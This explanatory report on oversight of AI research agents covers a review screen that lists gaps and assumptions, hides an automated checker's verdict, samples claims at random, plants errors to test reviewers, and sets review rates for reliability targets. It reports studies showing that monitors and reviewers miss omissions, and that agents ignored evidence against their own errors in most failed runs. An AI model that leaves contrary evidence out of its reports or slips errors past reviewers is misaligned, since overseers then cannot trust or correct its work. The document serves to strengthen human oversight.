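Reviewers can't discover from reading passages that the agent never made a particular search. The reviewer therefore starts with a short page that lists what the report had to cover, what the agent assumed, and what it looked for but didn't find. In a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, similar lists did not help people catch more wrong agent outputs, though people found the assumptions useful. The page includes gaps mainly because other checks miss them.

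Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71, and all 11 together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. In one paper, he removed the details of its pre-registration and the statement that it reported all its measures, and no system flagged that they were missing. Seven errors are too few to show that omissions are always the hardest to catch.

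The page should also list evidence that the agent found against its own claims. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain. An agent that ignored contrary evidence during the run may also leave it off the list, so a separate model should compile the list from the trace.

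### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

The screen hides the automated checker's verdict on each claim until the reviewer has read the claim and passage and chosen "supported", "not supported" or "can't tell". The reviewer still knows that the AI asserts the claim, because every claim in the report is the AI's. If the reviewer's answer differs from the checker's, the claim becomes a candidate for the two minutes set aside for opening a source.

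The evidence for holding back the verdict is fairly strong, since showing it made the DeepMind raters much worse when it was wrong. The evidence for revealing it afterwards is weaker. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in the meal-planning experiment but did not remove it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI's ratings of teaching videos and could revise their own. They revised 17% of their ratings where the AI's rating was right and 21% where it contained a planted error. Revealing the verdict afterwards may therefore do little harm, but people may also ignore it when it could help them.

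Showing the most doubtful claims first would reveal the checker's verdict on them to the reviewer. The software should choose these claims by rank, but mix them with the randomly selected ones and show them all in random order.

### Eight claims chosen at random

The random claims test the ranking. Suppose only two of the 40 claims are wrong and the reviewer checks eight at random. The first wrong claim stays out of the sample with a probability of 32/40. If it does, the other stays out with a probability of 31/39. The chance that the reviewer sees at least one is

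1 − (32/40 × 31/39) = 36%.

If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors in the claims they check, the chance of catching at least one falls to 19%. A clean sample is also poor evidence that a report is sound. Even if 11 of the 40 claims were wrong, a random sample of eight would contain none of them about 6% of the time.

The sample becomes much more useful when an organisation pools it across reports. Under the standard formula that Lijo gives, if k random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), at 95% confidence. That limit is 31% for the eight checks in one report and 1.9% for the 160 checks in 20 reports. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

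Those 20 reports also produce 120 judgments of top-ranked claims. If 24 of them were wrong (20%), compared with 16 of the 160 random ones (10%), chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. The team could then trust the ranking more and move two minutes from random claims to ranked ones. If the error rates were about equal, the ranking would waste the reviewer's time.

Random checks take time from claims that are more likely to be wrong, but they make the review less dependent on the checker. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, using assumed success rates. When reviewers checked only the cases that an AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the error target if the AI missed some detectable errors, and 21 did if it found them all. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised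 these numbers to 25 and 27.

### Friction, rotation and human checkpoints

A good screen can still fail if its reviewer is tired or no longer knows the subject. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction at important moments, such as asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an approval. They also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and regular practice at the underlying task without AI. Finally, they want a reviewer who doesn't benefit when the work is approved.

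They wrote a position paper that draws on research in other fields, and they didn't test any of the proposals on people reviewing agents. The proposals also differ greatly in how much of the reviewer's time they take. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer would use nearly five of the ten minutes if it appeared with all 14 claims, so it should appear only with claims that could do serious damage. Breaks and rotation take no time from the review itself, and they work even when reviewers haven't noticed that their judgment is slipping. When reviewers rotate into unassisted work, those sessions can also serve as the no-AI baseline for testing the screen.

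Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a different arrangement, in which people made decisions at three points in a research project. AI agents carried out social science studies on four datasets. In one version, they worked without human approval. In the other, a person chose the research question, approved the method before seeing the results, and decided whether the study was fit to publish. That version also used fixed, reproducible code for the data and statistics instead of code the AI wrote each time. Critical failures fell from 72 of 100 runs to 16.

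The scoring favoured human checkpoints. When a person refused to approve a flawed study, the researchers counted the run as a success because the flaw went no further. Of the 100 runs with checkpoints, 35 lacked a credible method but only 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 apparently passed because someone stopped them. Stopping a flawed study is a proper use of oversight, but someone who needed a finished study would have gone without one in at least 35% of runs, which is still far better than 72%.

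An additional experiment with 80 runs separated the effects of the two changes. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 20 runs in each cell.

| | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code for data | 45% | 70% |

Averaged over the other factor, checkpoints cut the failure rate by 20 percentage points and fixed code cut it by 30. With so few runs, the checkpoint effect may be due to chance, but the fixed-code effect probably isn't. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the checkpoints, so we can't calculate how many failures the checkpoints prevented per minute of review.

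The experiment suggests that the review screen should leave exact matching and arithmetic to ordinary software, as the quotation check does. It also suggests agreeing on the question and requirements before the agent starts, when they are easy to change, and giving the reviewer a button to withhold the whole report. The kind of friction Mitchell and colleagues propose could then protect that last decision, where a careless click does the most harm.

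### Planting errors to test the screen

The test should compare the full screen with a plain report that has ordinary source links, giving reviewers ten minutes with each. A team with more resources should also test the screen with one feature removed, such as the ranking, to see whether that feature helps.

The tester has to seed errors in the report before the automated checker and the ranking run. If the tester seeds errors only in claims that the reviewer is about to see, the result will exclude every error that the ranking would have hidden. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

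The errors should include wrong numbers, overstated conclusions, selective quotations and missing information, at several levels of difficulty. Litvak had to discard his first set because AI systems found nearly all the errors in it. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors, 41% of the middle-sized ones and 55% of the largest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) likewise found that most AI reviewers detected blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Catch rates can therefore be compared only if they were measured on the same set of errors.

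False rejections matter as much as catches. The *EduPanel* experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, a reviewer who judges 14 claims, two of them wrong, would on average catch 0.9 errors and reject 1.2 true claims. The test should also measure errors caught per minute of total review time, including time spent on true claims, because a screen that makes true claims slow to approve leaves less time for finding errors.

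The no-AI baseline may be lower than people expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors in a paper, and short training helped only modestly. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four with only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who could also question an AI agent about the research records found an average of 3.5.

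The paper's abstract describes this as 14 times as many errors. The ratio is correct, but the comparison group found only one planted error in total, so the true ratio could be very different. Of the 33 problems reported with the agent's help, 19 matched no planted error. Some may have been false alarms and others real mistakes that nobody had planted, so a test needs natural errors as well.

To count natural errors, a specialist can thoroughly check a random sample of finished reports without knowing which screen the reviewer used. Lijo recommends this blind audit for both assisted and unaided work, and divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a screen saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only when an escaped error does less harm than losing 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes.

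### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the wrong claims they open with the plain report and 60% with the new screen. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of opened seeded errors needed per screen is roughly

7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94.

This is about four times as many wrong outputs as each screen had in the last agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The number assumes the judgments are independent. If each reviewer judges eight seeded errors and each reviewer's results have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to 160 per screen, or 20 reviewers.

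Reviewers won't open every seeded error. If each report contains four and reviewers open half of them, collecting 94 judgments takes 47 reports, or nearly eight hours of reviewing per screen. But four seeded errors double the number of wrong claims in a report, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Planting one per report would be more realistic but would take 188 reports, or about 31 hours per screen. A company that reviews reports every day can collect the judgments gradually, but a small team may have to settle for detecting only large differences between screens.

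The same reviewers should use the screen for several weeks so that the tester can compare their early sessions with later ones. A display can hold people's attention just because it is new, and the short experiments on uncertainty displays and agent traces could not show whether a benefit lasts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when reviewers miss planted errors, they be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews.

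### How much review a reliability target requires

A manager may care less about catch rates than about how much work people must review before the final output is good enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure this for confidence routing. Reliability is

(share accepted without review × accuracy of that share) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review).

The method uses half of the available cases to pick the confidence threshold that meets the target with the least review. It then tests that threshold on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability also reaches the target.

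Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the development cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

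A low review rate can be misleading. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because the true figure could have been as low as 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement unless people reviewed every case.

Nobody reviewed these cases, though; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. By their calculations, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify if reviewers got fewer than about 81% right, and Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify below about 68%. A team can measure its reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it by counting how many seeded and natural errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

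The formula also gives the report's accuracy after review on the worked screen. Suppose the 14 claims the reviewer opens contain two of the report's four errors, and the reviewer rejects no true claims. Catching and correcting 40% of the errors they open would leave the report 92% right, and 60% would leave it 93% right. Even a perfect reviewer would reach only 95%, because the other two errors are among the 26 claims nobody opened. A team that needs 97% would have to improve the ranking, allow more time or request a shorter report.
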